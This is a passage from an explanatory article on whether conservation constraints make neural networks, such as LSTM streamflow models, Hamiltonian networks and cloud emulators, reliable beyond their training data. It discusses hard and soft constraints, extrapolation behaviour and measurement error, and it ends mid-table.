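# Do mass conservation and other physical constraints make neural networks reliable outside their training range?

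## What physical constraints are, and what it means to leave the training range

Scientists have long simulated rivers, clouds, sea ice and the atmosphere with models built from physical equations, and they now also use neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights so that the function's outputs match recorded data, but it doesn't require the outputs to obey physics. Many researchers therefore add physical constraints, which are requirements from physics that the outputs must meet, such as conservation of water or energy.

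Neural networks often predict today's streamflow better than conventional models do, but water managers also want to know how much water the same rivers will carry in a climate 4 °C warmer. Wi and Steinschneider (2024) point out in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections* that no observations from that climate exist to check the predictions. Conventional models are also a poor reference, because models that perform similarly on the historical record can give widely different projections. Researchers instead test networks on simulated warmer climates, past warm decades, storms withheld from training, and deliberately altered inputs.

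### The kinds of model

The neural network hydrologists use most is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. In *Rainfall–runoff modelling using Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) networks* (2018), Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues proposed using it to predict streamflow from weather. Each training example pairs one day's measured flow with the weather of the days before it. Training starts from random weights. Each step computes the average squared difference between predicted and measured flow over a batch of 512 examples, calculates how that error would change with each weight, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Training passes through the whole record many times.

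Older recurrent networks, which also read a series one step at a time, retain little beyond about ten steps. A catchment (the land that drains to one point on a river) has a far longer memory, since snow and groundwater can delay water by months or years. An LSTM carries a list of numbers, the cell state c, from day to day and updates it by

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

Here g(t) is candidate new information, computed from the day's weather and the network's previous internal output. The forget gate f(t) and the input gate i(t) are fractions between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state stays and how much of the new information enters. A third gate controls how much of the state reaches the output. The cell state resembles a store of water, but no term in the equation makes the water that leaves equal the rain that came in.

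A process-based model starts from explicit equations for stores and flows of water. HBV, a widely used Swedish model, uses air temperature to determine whether precipitation falls as snow, melts the snow on warm days, and passes the water through soil and groundwater stores to the river. The version used in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025) has 13 parameters. An LSTM of the size that Wi and Steinschneider trained has about 300,000 weights, but the same weights serve every catchment, whereas hydrologists usually calibrate a process-based model separately for each one. Even with few parameters and explicit equations, process-based models also lose accuracy in periods whose climate differs from that of the calibration years, as Bohl, Wood and colleagues note in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate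 conditions* (2026).

Hybrid models keep process equations but use a neural network to set the equations' parameters or replace parts of them. In the hybrid that Baste and colleagues tested, an LSTM takes weather data as input and supplies 210 parameters every day, 13 for each of 16 copies of HBV and two for routing water to the gauge. The HBV equations then calculate how the water moves.

An emulator is a network trained on the output of a computationally intensive simulation instead of on measurements. *Physics-Informed CNN-LSTM for Street-Scale Urban Flood Prediction* (2026) cites one for urban flooding that runs much faster than the physics model it emulates. Unlike developers of streamflow networks, emulator developers can run the original simulation in a warmer climate and compare its output with the network's. This comparison measures agreement with the simulation, which may itself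 be wrong about a warmer climate.

### The water balance, evapotranspiration and a score for streamflow

Hydrologists express water as a depth in millimetres spread over the catchment. Over any period,

P = Q + E + ΔS

where P is precipitation, Q is runoff, E is evapotranspiration (evaporation plus the water that plants give off) and ΔS is the change in storage. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HydroTuring*, a set of physical tests for hydrologic models, use a fuller version. It adds exchange with the outside, such as groundwater that crosses the catchment boundary, and human withdrawals, and it divides storage among soil, snow, plant canopy, groundwater and river channel.

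A conservation constraint requires a model's inputs, outputs and stores to satisfy such a balance. Modellers can impose a hard constraint by building the balance into the network's structure, so that it holds for every input up to rounding error. Or they can impose a soft constraint by adding a penalty for violations to the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. The penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out. An unconstrained network has neither kind of constraint.

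Potential evapotranspiration, or PET, is the amount of water that would evaporate and transpire if supply were unlimited. Actual evapotranspiration is much lower when the soil is dry. Hydrologists calculate PET from weather data. Some formulas rely almost entirely on temperature, and others on the energy available at the surface, which comes mostly from sunlight.

For accuracy, the usual streamflow score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

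NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − simulated flow)² ÷ Σ(observed − mean observed flow)²

A perfect simulation scores 1, predicting the mean flow every day scores 0, and a model that does worse than that scores below 0.

### Three ways to leave the training range

Inputs lie outside the training range, or out of distribution, when the training data did not cover them. This is easy to check for a single input variable, but Baste and colleagues concede that "extrapolation" is hard to define technically when there are many. Li and colleagues divide each of six quantities, among them precipitation, temperature and soil water, into ten bands, which makes a million combinations. A daily record of 40 years has 14,610 entries, so it can include at most 1.5% of them. That figure exaggerates the gap because many of the combinations never occur in nature (deep snow in great heat, for instance), but even a long record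 misses a lot of possible weather.

A model's predictions outside its training range depend on its form. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) compares several forms. A linear regression extends its straight line, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, returns the outputs of the closest training examples. A neural network's output depends on its fitted weights and the shape of its internal functions, and Beucler and colleagues see no reason why it should be right far from the data. They found that training on the same data in different ways could produce drastically different predictions outside its range.

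A record storm is the clearest example of leaving the training range, because one input exceeds every value seen before. Baste and colleagues trained an LSTM on 196 Swiss catchments and then fed it storms of a size expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The network could not produce a flow above 73 mm a day, however much rain it was given, even though the training data contained a flow of 183 mm in a day. Its output is a weighted sum of quantities that each stay between −1 and 1, so the fitted weights set a maximum flow.

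Familiar values can also occur in an unfamiliar combination. Mild spring temperatures and weak midwinter sunlight are both common, for example, but they rarely occur on the same day. Wi and Steinschneider produced many such days when they added 4 °C to a historical temperature record and left the sunlight unchanged. Checking each input's range separately would miss most of these days. Wi and Steinschneider acknowledge that real warming also brings related changes in humidity, radiation and heavy rainfall, so some of a network's error in such a test may come from the artificial weather.

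Some correlations hold in the training data but break later. Warm days are mostly sunny, and across 531 catchments in the United States, Wi and Steinschneider report a median correlation of 0.85 between daily temperature and solar radiation. Sunlight supplies much of the energy for evaporation, but a network fitted to that record can predict water losses about as well by attributing them to temperature. This misattribution does not hurt predictions while temperature and sunlight rise and fall together, but greenhouse warming raises temperature without a matching rise in sunlight. Unlike a gap in the data, the misattribution can then distort predictions even for days that look ordinary.

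Training a network across a continent gives it data from warm catchments, but those data are an imperfect guide to how cool catchments will respond to warming, because warmer catchments also tend to get more sunlight. Wi and Steinschneider paired American catchments with nearly equal precipitation. Where one was 4 °C warmer than the other, its PET was about 20% higher, but its sunlight was also about 9% stronger. When they instead warmed each catchment by 4 °C and held incoming sunlight fixed, the calculated PET rose by a median of only 11.5%. A network that applies what it learned from today's warmer catchments to cooler ones as they warm would therefore include the effect of extra sunlight that the warming will not bring.

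### How much physics a constraint supplies

Physical constraints differ greatly in how much they restrict a model's predictions. From weakest to strongest, they can require a closed budget, bound individual flows, set the direction of a response, use variables whose distribution changes little with climate, or specify the full process equations. The order is loose because a model can satisfy a stronger constraint but not a weaker one, for example by responding in the right direction without conserving water.

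Suppose a catchment receives 1,000 mm of precipitation in a year and its storage does not change. A closed budget requires runoff and evapotranspiration to add up to 1,000 mm but allows any split between them. If evapotranspiration also cannot exceed PET, and PET is 500 mm, runoff must be at least 500 mm, which excludes half of the possible splits. Wi and Steinschneider built the PET limit into a mass-conserving LSTM. Bounds can also be soft. Adombi (2025), in *Scientific machine learning in Hydrology*, describes a penalty that is zero while a soil's hydraulic conductivity (how easily water passes through it) is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻², and grows as the value moves outside that range.

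Knowing the direction of a response constrains how one prediction compares with another. If the air warms and the rain stays the same, evaporative demand rises and annual runoff should fall, at least where no glacier adds meltwater. This rule alone doesn't limit the size of the fall, so 1 mm and 200 mm would both satisfy it.

Beucler and colleagues change the network's inputs instead. Specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air, has an upper limit that rises almost exponentially with temperature, so a warmer climate contains values above any in training data from a cooler one. They replace it with relative humidity, which is specific humidity divided by that limit and stays mostly between 0 and 1 in both climates. They replace temperature with the buoyancy of a rising plume of air, which directly affects whether storm clouds form. With these inputs, data from the warmer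 climate are much closer to the training data. The method does not enforce a budget, and it depends on finding input variables whose physical effects are nearly the same in both climates.

Full process equations constrain a model the most, and once their parameters are set, they determine even the size of a response. Any errors in the equations also become part of the model. Wi and Steinschneider cite an evaluation in which hybrid models did worse than a standard LSTM in cold regions, arid regions and basins with heavy human influence, because the process equations were deficient there.

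The usual labels do not reflect these differences. Adombi describes a field in which many methods have been developed independently, with little common vocabulary. In his general scheme for "physics-informed" learning, the training loss is a sum, with adjustable weights, of the misfit to data, violations of the governing equations, and violations of expert rules such as admissible ranges or monotonic relationships. A network may use any combination of these terms. Wi and Steinschneider apply the same label to a network that only conserves mass, to one that also caps losses at PET, and to earlier networks that took a process-based model's output as an extra input.

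Many apparent contradictions in the literature about whether physics helps networks extrapolate arise because studies test different uses of physics. Beucler and colleagues report earlier work in which a network for cloud processes made large errors in a climate 4 °C warmer, even after its developers enforced conservation laws to machine precision. In a similar task, Beucler and colleagues removed most of the error by changing the input variables. These results can both be true, because the first concerns enforcing conservation and the second concerns the choice of variables.

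### Three meanings of "reliable"

The word "reliable" can mean that a model obeys a physical law, that it responds correctly to a change, or that its errors are small.

A model can predict runoff accurately even if it violates conservation of mass. Li and colleagues calibrated two simple models to the same daily runoff record. The first conserves water and scored an NSE of 0.97. The second sends 15% of its water to a sink that never appears in its outputs, yet it scored 0.93, and a common guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good. A model can also conserve mass and predict runoff badly. Another of their test models balances its water budget by evaporating all precipitation, which leaves no water in the river.

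How accurately a model predicts flow is also separate from how accurately it predicts the change in flow between climates. A model that overestimates flow by 100 mm a year in both a cool and a warm climate is inaccurate in each, but it predicts the change between them exactly. An LSTM can do the opposite. In Wi and Steinschneider's 4 °C experiment, LSTM predictions matched the historical record very well but exaggerated the loss of water under warming. Small errors in both climates would show that a model predicts the change well, but the future climate has not been observed.

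Bohl and colleagues distinguish a model's accuracy from its generalizability, which they define as the change in accuracy between a climate like that of the calibration years and a different one. In their comparison, the LSTM lost the most accuracy in warmer years but was still the most accurate model overall. Its higher accuracy is the better guide for river forecasts under the conditions they tested, but its steeper decline is a reason for caution in a climate well beyond those conditions, where its lead may not last.

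## How conservation is built into a network, and what it leaves undetermined

A modeller can enforce a conservation law by changing what training rewards or by changing how the network calculates its outputs. Either way, the law must first become an equation in the network's inputs and outputs. If x is the list of inputs and y the list of p outputs, then n linear conservation laws take the form

C[x; y] = 0

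where [x; y] is the two lists joined end to end and C is a table of fixed coefficients with one row per law. For a catchment whose storage doesn't change over the year, C has a single row, with coefficients of 1 for precipitation and −1 for runoff and evapotranspiration, so that P − Q − E = 0.

*Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2021) uses this form for a network that predicts how clouds and convection redistribute heat and water in a column of air. The network has to conserve energy, water, longwave radiation and shortwave radiation, so C has four rows, with a column for each of the 304 inputs and 218 outputs. A nonlinear law can often take the same form after a change of variables. For example, if the law contains eˣ, the modeller can give the network eˣ as an input instead of x.

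### A penalty in the training loss

To impose a soft constraint, Beucler and colleagues train the network on a weighted sum:

loss = α × violation + (1 − α) × error

The violation is the mean square of C[x; y] over the laws, and the error is the mean squared difference between predictions and data. The modeller chooses α between 0, which leaves the network unconstrained, and 1, where training ignores the data and any prediction that closes the budgets has zero loss.

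The penalty acts only during training, so nothing in the trained network corrects a violation, and unfamiliar inputs may produce larger violations than the training inputs did. Since calculating a violation requires no measured outputs, a modeller could also train with the penalty on invented inputs from a warmer climate, but this still wouldn't guarantee conservation.

Small violations matter most when a model runs for a long time on its own output. *Neural equilibria for long-term prediction of nonlinear conservation laws* (2025) notes that ordinary training may leave a small violation, which can accumulate from step to step. A model that creates 0.01 mm of water a day gains less than 4 mm in a year, but about 365 mm in a century. Raising the penalty weight α can help, but large weights often make training unstable or inefficient, according to *Adaptive Correction for Ensuring Conservation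 Laws in Neural Operators* (2025), which concerns networks that map one whole field, such as a temperature map, to another.

### Outputs calculated from the budget

Beucler and colleagues propose a hard constraint, which they call an architecture-constrained network, that uses the conservation laws to calculate some of the outputs. If there are p outputs and n laws, the trainable part of the network predicts p − n outputs, and fixed layers then solve C[x; y] = 0 for the other n. With 218 outputs and four laws, the trainable part predicts 214 values and the fixed layers calculate the other four.

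The fixed layers solve one law at a time. In the longwave budget, for example, the heating summed over the air column must equal the difference between the radiation fluxes at its top and bottom. Once the network predicts the heating and one of the fluxes, a fixed layer calculates the other by subtraction. Training compares all 218 outputs with the data, so errors in the four calculated values also change the weights. That would not happen if the modeller trained an ordinary network on 214 outputs and calculated the last four afterwards.

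The budget then holds for any input, however far from the training data, but errors remain. In a catchment model that predicts runoff and calculates evapotranspiration as P − Q, a runoff estimate that is 30 mm too high makes evapotranspiration 30 mm too low. When a budget has many terms, the error in the calculated output combines the errors in all the others. Beucler and colleagues found systematically larger errors in the calculated outputs, and they suggest giving those outputs extra weight in the loss.

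### Water that moves between stores

Streamflow models need a different design because water can stay in a catchment for months, so the budget has to close over time as well as on each day. Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, turned the LSTM's cell state into a set of water stores. On day t, with rainfall x(t), the model calculates

m(t) = R(t) c(t−1) + i(t) x(t)

c(t) = (1 − o(t)) × m(t)

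h(t) = o(t) × m(t)

Here c(t−1) lists the water left in each store from the day before. The redistribution matrix R(t) moves water between stores, the input gate i(t) divides the new rain among them, and m(t) is the amount each store then holds. The output gate o(t) sets the fraction of each store's water that leaves. The amount that leaves is h(t), and the rest stays for the next day.

Temperature, sunlight and catchment properties influence the gates but are not conserved. The network uses these inputs and the current distribution of water to calculate a positive score for each store, then divides the scores by their sum so that the shares of new rain add up to 1. It does the same for each column of R(t), which lists where one store's water goes. The output gate does not require this step, because any fraction between 0 and 1 splits a store's water into a part that leaves and a part that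 stays.

The outflow from one store, the loss cell, represents evapotranspiration and any other water that never reaches the river. Streamflow is the sum of the outflows from all the other stores.

Suppose a model has an ordinary store with 50 mm of water and a loss cell with 10 mm, and 20 mm of rain falls. The input gate sends 16 mm of the rain to the ordinary store and 4 mm to the loss cell. The redistribution matrix moves another 5 mm from the ordinary store to the loss cell, so they hold 61 mm and 19 mm. If the output gate releases a tenth of the water in the ordinary store and half of the water in the loss cell, 6.1 mm flows to the river and 9.5 mm leaves as loss. That leaves 54.9 mm in the ordinary store and 9.5 mm in the loss cell. These four amounts add up to 80 mm, which is the original 60 mm plus the rain. Other weights would divide the 80 mm differently, but the total would be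 the same.

Hoedt and colleagues prove that, over any number of days, the water in storage at the end equals the initial storage plus all rainfall minus all outflow. They also broke conservation in one part of the model at a time and retrained it on five river basins. Accuracy fell most when the redistribution matrix no longer conserved water. This suggests the parts work well together, but five basins are a small sample, and they tested the model on ordinary flow records rather than in a new climate.

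### A limit on the losses

The loss cell can take any amount of water that the model holds. Wi and Steinschneider point out that this freedom helps when recorded rainfall is too high, but that it also lets the model remove more water than could physically evaporate. Their MC-LSTM-PET adds one term to the streamflow equation:

streamflow = outflow of the ordinary stores + max(0, loss-cell outflow − PET)

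If the loss cell releases 5 mm on a day when potential evapotranspiration (PET) is 3 mm, the model counts 3 mm as loss and adds the other 2 mm to that day's streamflow. The water balance still closes, and daily loss never exceeds PET. This is a simple way to enforce the limit, but sending the excess straight to the river instead of back into the soil is not realistic.

The rule assumes that water leaves only by evapotranspiration or through the river. Wi and Steinschneider consider this reasonable for the Great Lakes catchments they studied, which are larger than 200 km², fairly flat and not arid. The assumption would be wrong where a lot of groundwater crosses the catchment boundary or where a canal diverts water. The limit on water loss also depends on the PET formula, and is too high if the formula overestimates PET.

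### How much error a closed budget removes

Besides calculating the last few outputs from the budget, a modeller can spread a correction over all of them. Orthogonal projection makes the smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, that satisfies the laws. If A is the part of C that multiplies the outputs, and r = C[x; y] is the violation, the corrected outputs are

y′ = y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹r

*ConCerNet* (2023) uses a formula of this kind to remove the part of a predicted motion that would change a conserved quantity. *A Frobenius-Optimal Projection for Enforcing Linear Conservation in Learned Dynamical Models* (2025) proves that, for models whose rates of change are linear in the current state, the projection is the smallest correction that enforces a set of linear conservation laws. A minimal correction leaves the rest of what the model learned unchanged, including any mistakes that don't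 affect the conserved quantities.

If the true outputs obey the laws, the violation r equals Ae, so it comes entirely from the prediction error e. Projection removes the part of e that violates the laws and leaves the perpendicular part, which satisfies them. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared error falls by the squared length of the removed part. The table shows three predictions for a catchment with 1,000 mm of rain, 400 mm of runoff and 600 mm of loss.

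| Predicted runoff and loss (mm) | After projection (mm) | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430 and 610 | 410 and 590 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 440 and 600 | 420 and 580 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 430 and 570 | 430 and 570 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

In the second row, the projection halves the total error but makes the loss estimate, which was exactly right, 20 mm too low. In the third row, the errors in runoff and loss cancel, so the budget already closes and the projection changes nothing, even though this prediction has the largest error of the three.

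With n independent laws and p outputs, projection removes only the error that lies in n of the p possible directions. If errors spread evenly in all directions, it removes n/p of the squared error on average. That is half for a catchment with one law and two outputs, but only 4/218, or about 2%, for the air column. Real errors are not spread evenly, so the actual share can be higher or lower. For example, if a network makes all its layers of air too moist, those errors add up in the water budget, and projection removes a larger share.

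This geometry describes a correction to a finished prediction. Training with the constraint in place also changes the weights, which could improve other parts of the prediction. Beucler and colleagues derive an equation that links violations to errors, but conclude that it can't be used to predict whether a constrained network will be more accurate. They expect constraints to help for systems with few degrees of freedom (independent quantities that can vary), but not necessarily for systems with many.

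*Guaranteeing Conservation Laws with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2024) compares three versions of a network trained to satisfy a differential equation. One adds a projection, one adds a soft conservation penalty, and the plain network has neither. Projection greatly reduced the conservation error but only slightly improved the predicted state. Projection predicted the state most accurately on two of the three datasets, and the plain network did so on the third.

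*Learning Physical Models that Can Respect Conservation Laws* (2023) found that predictions for the harder versions of a diffusion problem had a lower squared error when the method allowed a small violation of the conservation law than when it enforced the law exactly. The method corrects a prediction more where its estimated uncertainty is greater, so the correction is not orthogonal and can increase the squared error even when the law is true.

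For streamflow, conservation restricts the prediction even less than the two-output example suggests, because gauges measure rain and runoff but usually not water loss. If an MC-LSTM predicts 430 mm of runoff when the river carried 400 mm, it can lower its estimate of the loss by 30 mm, and the water budget will still balance despite the error.

### Two closed budgets for one warmer catchment

Conservation also leaves the response to warming undetermined. Suppose the catchment in the table warms and its PET rises from 650 to 725 mm a year, while its rainfall stays at 1,000 mm and its storage doesn't change from one year to the next. Two mass-conserving models reproduce today's 400 mm of runoff and 600 mm of loss, but in the warmer climate one predicts 370 mm of runoff and the other 320 mm. The numbers are illustrative, although the rise in PET matches the median that Wi and Steinschneider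 calculated for 4 °C of warming.

| | Rain (mm) | PET (mm) | Loss (mm) | Runoff (mm) | Change in runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1,000 | 650 | 600 | 400 | – |
| Warmer, model A | 1,000 | 725 | 630 | 370 | −7.5% |
| Warmer, model B | 1,000 | 725 | 680 | 320 | −20% |

Both budgets close exactly and runoff falls in both models, as expected, but it falls by 30 mm in model A and 80 mm in model B. A reservoir operator would plan very differently for these two outcomes. A yearly PET limit rules out neither, because evapotranspiration stays below 725 mm in both models. The limit only requires at least 275 mm of runoff.

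The daily limit in the MC-LSTM-PET is stricter because PET left unused on one day does not carry over to the next. If 60 mm of the year's PET falls on days when the loss cell releases no water, the yearly loss cannot exceed 665 mm, which rules out model B's prediction but not model A's. How much the limit excludes depends on the timing of the loss-cell outflow, which the model learns from data.

Choosing between 370 and 320 mm requires a rule for how much the actual loss rises when PET rises. If the loss stayed at its present 92% of PET, it would reach 669 mm and runoff would fall by 17%. If dry soil held the rise in loss to half the rise in PET, runoff would fall by about 9%. Both rules conserve mass. A network learns its own rule from the training record.

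### Predictions far from the training data

A network's predictions far from its training data depend on the shape of the function it computes. In a feedforward network, the simplest kind, each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z) for an input z. Each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output that rises linearly with z. The whole network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. As an input moves outward in any fixed direction, it eventually passes the last point where a unit switches, and from there the output follows a straight line.

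Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show that this happens quickly. They consider a two-layer ReLU network and inputs tv at a growing distance t along a direction v. For any further step of size h, they prove that

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → βh as t → ∞

where the slope β depends on the direction and on the training data. The difference from a constant slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that trains in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of different depths and widths, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in predictions beyond the training range.

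Extrapolating along a straight line is sometimes accurate enough. The maximum pressure of water vapour in air rises almost exponentially with temperature, but a line that continues the slope at 30 °C is only 2% too low at 34 °C and 9% too low at 40 °C, by the formula Wi and Steinschneider use. A wrong slope can cause larger errors than the missing curvature. Xu and colleagues prove that a ReLU network learns the right slopes for a linear target if its training data are plentiful and extend in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when the data were missing some directions. They suggest this is one reason accidental correlations worsen extrapolation, since correlated inputs, such as temperature and sunlight, leave some combinations out of the data.

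A hard conservation constraint does not stop a ReLU network from extrapolating along straight lines. In the network of Beucler and colleagues, the trainable part uses a variant of ReLU that also consists of straight segments, and the layers that close the budgets are linear, so all the outputs follow straight lines far from the training data. The errors in these outputs cancel in the budget, so the conservation laws hold at any distance from the data, even if the slopes are wrong.

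These results don't automatically apply to networks that use smooth functions in place of ReLU. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured this for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that approaches zero on one side and a straight line on the other. The GELU network's predictions diverged from the target on both sides of the data, although one might expect them to flatten out on one side, as a single GELU unit does.

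The standard LSTM behaves differently again. Its output is a weighted sum of bounded quantities, which gave the Swiss network described earlier its maximum flow. With fitted weights w and a constant b, no flow can exceed

b + Σ|w|

Baste and colleagues found that the gates can also block extreme rain before it reaches the cell state, so the practical maximum is lower still.

An MC-LSTM has no such maximum, because its stores hold actual amounts of water. The only upper limit on a store is the initial storage plus all the rain that has fallen. In Hoedt and colleagues' version, the gates depend on the weather and on each store's share of the water, but not on the day's rainfall, so flow on the day of a storm increases linearly with that day's rain. In the earlier two-store example, each extra millimetre of rain adds 0.08 mm to that day's flow, so 200 mm of rain instead of 20 mm would raise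 it from 6.1 to 20.5 mm. Wi and Steinschneider's version also feeds rainfall into the gates, so its response can be nonlinear. Real catchments usually turn a growing share of rain into runoff as a storm gets larger, because more of the ground becomes saturated. Removing the maximum allows a model to predict larger floods but doesn't ensure that it reproduces this pattern.

Temperature affects an MC-LSTM only through its gates, which are fitted functions. Rocha and colleagues give a general rule that applies here: an output is limited by every fitted component used to calculate it. The total water in an MC-LSTM is exact because it depends only on addition and on shares that sum to 1. The division between river and loss depends on the fitted gates, so it can be wrong in a warmer climate even though the total is right. Their broader claim, that a model generalizes beyond its data only if it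 represents the true mechanism exactly, is too strict for many practical purposes. In the vapour-pressure example, an approximation remains useful for several degrees outside its range.

### When measured rain and runoff do not balance

The projection argument assumes that the true values obey the law. Real catchments conserve water, but the measured water budget may not balance. Rain gauges miss some precipitation, a few gauges may represent a large area badly, and groundwater can enter from outside the catchment. The hydrologist Keith Beven has suggested that this might explain why unconstrained networks predict streamflow better than models that force the budget to balance.

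Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, note that the MC-LSTM can remove surplus water but has no source of water besides recorded precipitation. Suppose a mountain catchment receives 1,000 mm of precipitation a year, of which gauges record only 750 mm, and 800 mm reaches the river. Over many years, an MC-LSTM cannot average more than 750 mm of runoff a year, even if it removes none. An unconstrained LSTM can learn to predict 800 mm.

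If the gauges instead record too much rain, the loss cell can hide the error. In the catchment with 400 mm of runoff and 600 mm of true loss, a model given a recorded rainfall of 1,100 mm gets the runoff right by putting 700 mm in the loss cell, 100 mm more than was really lost. A stricter physical limit leaves less room to compensate for bad data. The MC-LSTM-PET caps loss at PET, which is 650 mm here, so it has to send at least 450 mm to the river, 50 mm more than the river carries.

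The same problem affects other hard constraints. *Adaptive Correction for Ensuring Conservation Laws in Neural Operators* proves that its exact correction does not reduce a network's ability to fit data, but only for data that obey the law. Suppose the recorded rainfall is 1,000 mm, but separate estimates put runoff at 400 mm and evapotranspiration at 640 mm. A prediction that closes the budget has to miss these two values by a combined 40 mm. A soft constraint with α = 0.5 would give a best fit of 384 mm and 624 mm, which leaves 8 mm of the imbalance.

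An unconstrained network can learn to compensate for gauges that miss precipitation, but the correction works only as long as the gauges keep missing the same share. Gauges usually miss more snow than rain, so a correction learned from snowy winters could add too much water when more precipitation falls as rain. In the historical test by Frame and colleagues, forcing the water balance to close explained only a small part of the accuracy gap between conventional hydrological models and LSTMs.

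### Small systems, where conservation determines more

Conservation helps more when it covers most of what a model has to predict. Hoedt and colleagues trained networks to add two marked numbers in a list of 100, with every number between 0 and 0.5, and then tested them on numbers up to 5. The mean squared error was 0.8 for the mass-conserving LSTM (MC-LSTM) and 21.4 for the LSTM. When the networks had to add 20 numbers instead of two, the errors were 0.6 and 9.5. The answer in this task is the conserved total, so a model only has to store the marked numbers and ignore the others.

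A frictionless weight on a spring comes close to this. Its state is its position x and velocity v. With a mass of 1 and a spring stiffness of 10, its energy is 5x² + ½v². If it starts at rest at x = 1, its energy is 5, so its speed at x = 0 must be √10, or about 3.2. Energy conservation fixes the speed at every position and leaves only the direction and timing undetermined. But a model that conserves energy exactly and runs 10% slow will still be on the opposite side from the real weight after five cycles.

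Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, built conservation into networks for such systems. Instead of predicting motion directly, their network learns a single function H(q, p) of position q and momentum p, which plays the role of energy. The motion then follows from the equations of classical mechanics:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

H stays constant along any motion that follows these equations. Greydanus and colleagues reported that their network trained faster and generalized better than an ordinary one, and energy conservation is a natural explanation.

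Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, tested that explanation. They compared Hamiltonian networks with neural ODEs, which learn the rates of change directly and don't have to conserve anything. They simulated chains of pendulums and pendulums on springs, and ran each trained model for 20 times the length of its training sequences. The Hamiltonian networks predicted the motion better. But when models that predicted the motion equally well were compared, the Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than the neural ODEs, and the energy error grew steadily with time in both.

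A Hamiltonian network conserves the energy function it has learned, H, which can differ from the real one. Training compares rates of change, which depend only on the slopes of H. Two functions can have almost the same slopes everywhere and still differ a lot in value.

Gruver and colleagues then looked for the source of the better predictions. Adding a penalty that pushed neural ODEs towards Hamiltonian structure brought no consistent benefit. A much simpler rule, which many Hamiltonian networks include, did help. It sets the rate of change of position equal to velocity, so the network only has to learn the acceleration. Neural ODEs with this rule matched the Hamiltonian networks on many of the systems. The Hamiltonian networks still did better on systems described by angles, where the energy is a simpler function to learn than the accelerations. Both advantages come from giving the network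 an easier problem, and neither requires conservation. The experiments cover simulated mechanical systems, so they don't rule out a benefit from conservation elsewhere.

Building a conservation law into a network can make it less accurate when the system does not obey that law. A swinging pendulum loses energy to friction, for example, and Gruver and colleagues found that Hamiltonian networks without an extra term for outside forces fitted such systems poorly. An MC-LSTM can treat the lost energy as an outflow. On simulated pendulums with friction, Hoedt and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.01 for the MC-LSTM and 0.07 for an LSTM. Without friction, they found no significant difference between the MC-LSTM and a Hamiltonian network.

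In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested soft guidance on a projectile, a pendulum and a weight on a spring. At each step, a correction nudged their generative model towards constant energy. The model predicted the paths accurately, but the energy along them still varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the reference simulations. The ratios are this large because the energy in the reference simulations was almost perfectly constant, and the model's own variation was small. For the pendulum, it was typically 0.02, while the energy of different swings ranged over more than 10 units.

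In their other experiment, they trained a network to find a quantity that stays constant along each path but differs between paths. The network had no information about the true energy, and the quantity it found had almost no correlation with energy for the pendulum and the spring. Many quantities can meet such a conservation requirement. For example, a projectile without air resistance has constant horizontal velocity as well as constant energy.

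More recently, Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026) argue in *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition* that an ordinary network tends to learn too smooth an energy function, even when it preserves the Hamiltonian equations perfectly. They build the energy function from smaller functions, each of which describes one kind of interaction between parts of the system and applies wherever that interaction occurs. Their model predicted long motions more accurately than other networks with built-in Hamiltonian structure and generalized more reliably to energy levels absent from training. Because the other networks also preserve that structure, the gain has to come from how the model represents the energy.

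## Cloud and convection networks tested in a simulated warmer climate

Climate models divide the atmosphere into columns that are usually tens of kilometres wide or more, but the air currents that form clouds can be as small as 100 m across. The models therefore need an additional formula, called a parameterization, for the combined effect of the clouds in each column. The air-column network described earlier, with its four conservation laws, is one such parameterization. *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018) examined separately whether such networks conserve energy and how far they generalize beyond their training climate.

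### An ocean planet, 4 K warmer

The training data come from a simulated planet with no land, where sea-surface temperature falls from the equator to the poles in a fixed, realistic pattern. The atmosphere is divided into 8,192 columns, each containing a small, detailed cloud model. This model calculates how much storms and radiation heat or cool each layer of air and how much water each layer gains or loses. The network learns to reproduce these results from the column's temperature, humidity and other conditions, with much less computing.

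To test the network, researchers repeat the simulation with the sea surface 4 K (4 °C) warmer everywhere. They give the network columns from the warmer simulation and compare its outputs with the cloud model's, which they treat as correct.

Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling*, ran this test on a linear regression and four networks: one with no constraint, two with soft constraints (penalty weights α of 0.01 and 0.5) and one with a hard constraint. The table shows the mean squared error and the mean squared violation of the conservation laws, both in W² m⁻⁴. The square root of each number gives the typical size of the error or violation in watts per square metre.

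| Model | Error, training climate | Error, +4 K | Violation, training climate | Violation, +4 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
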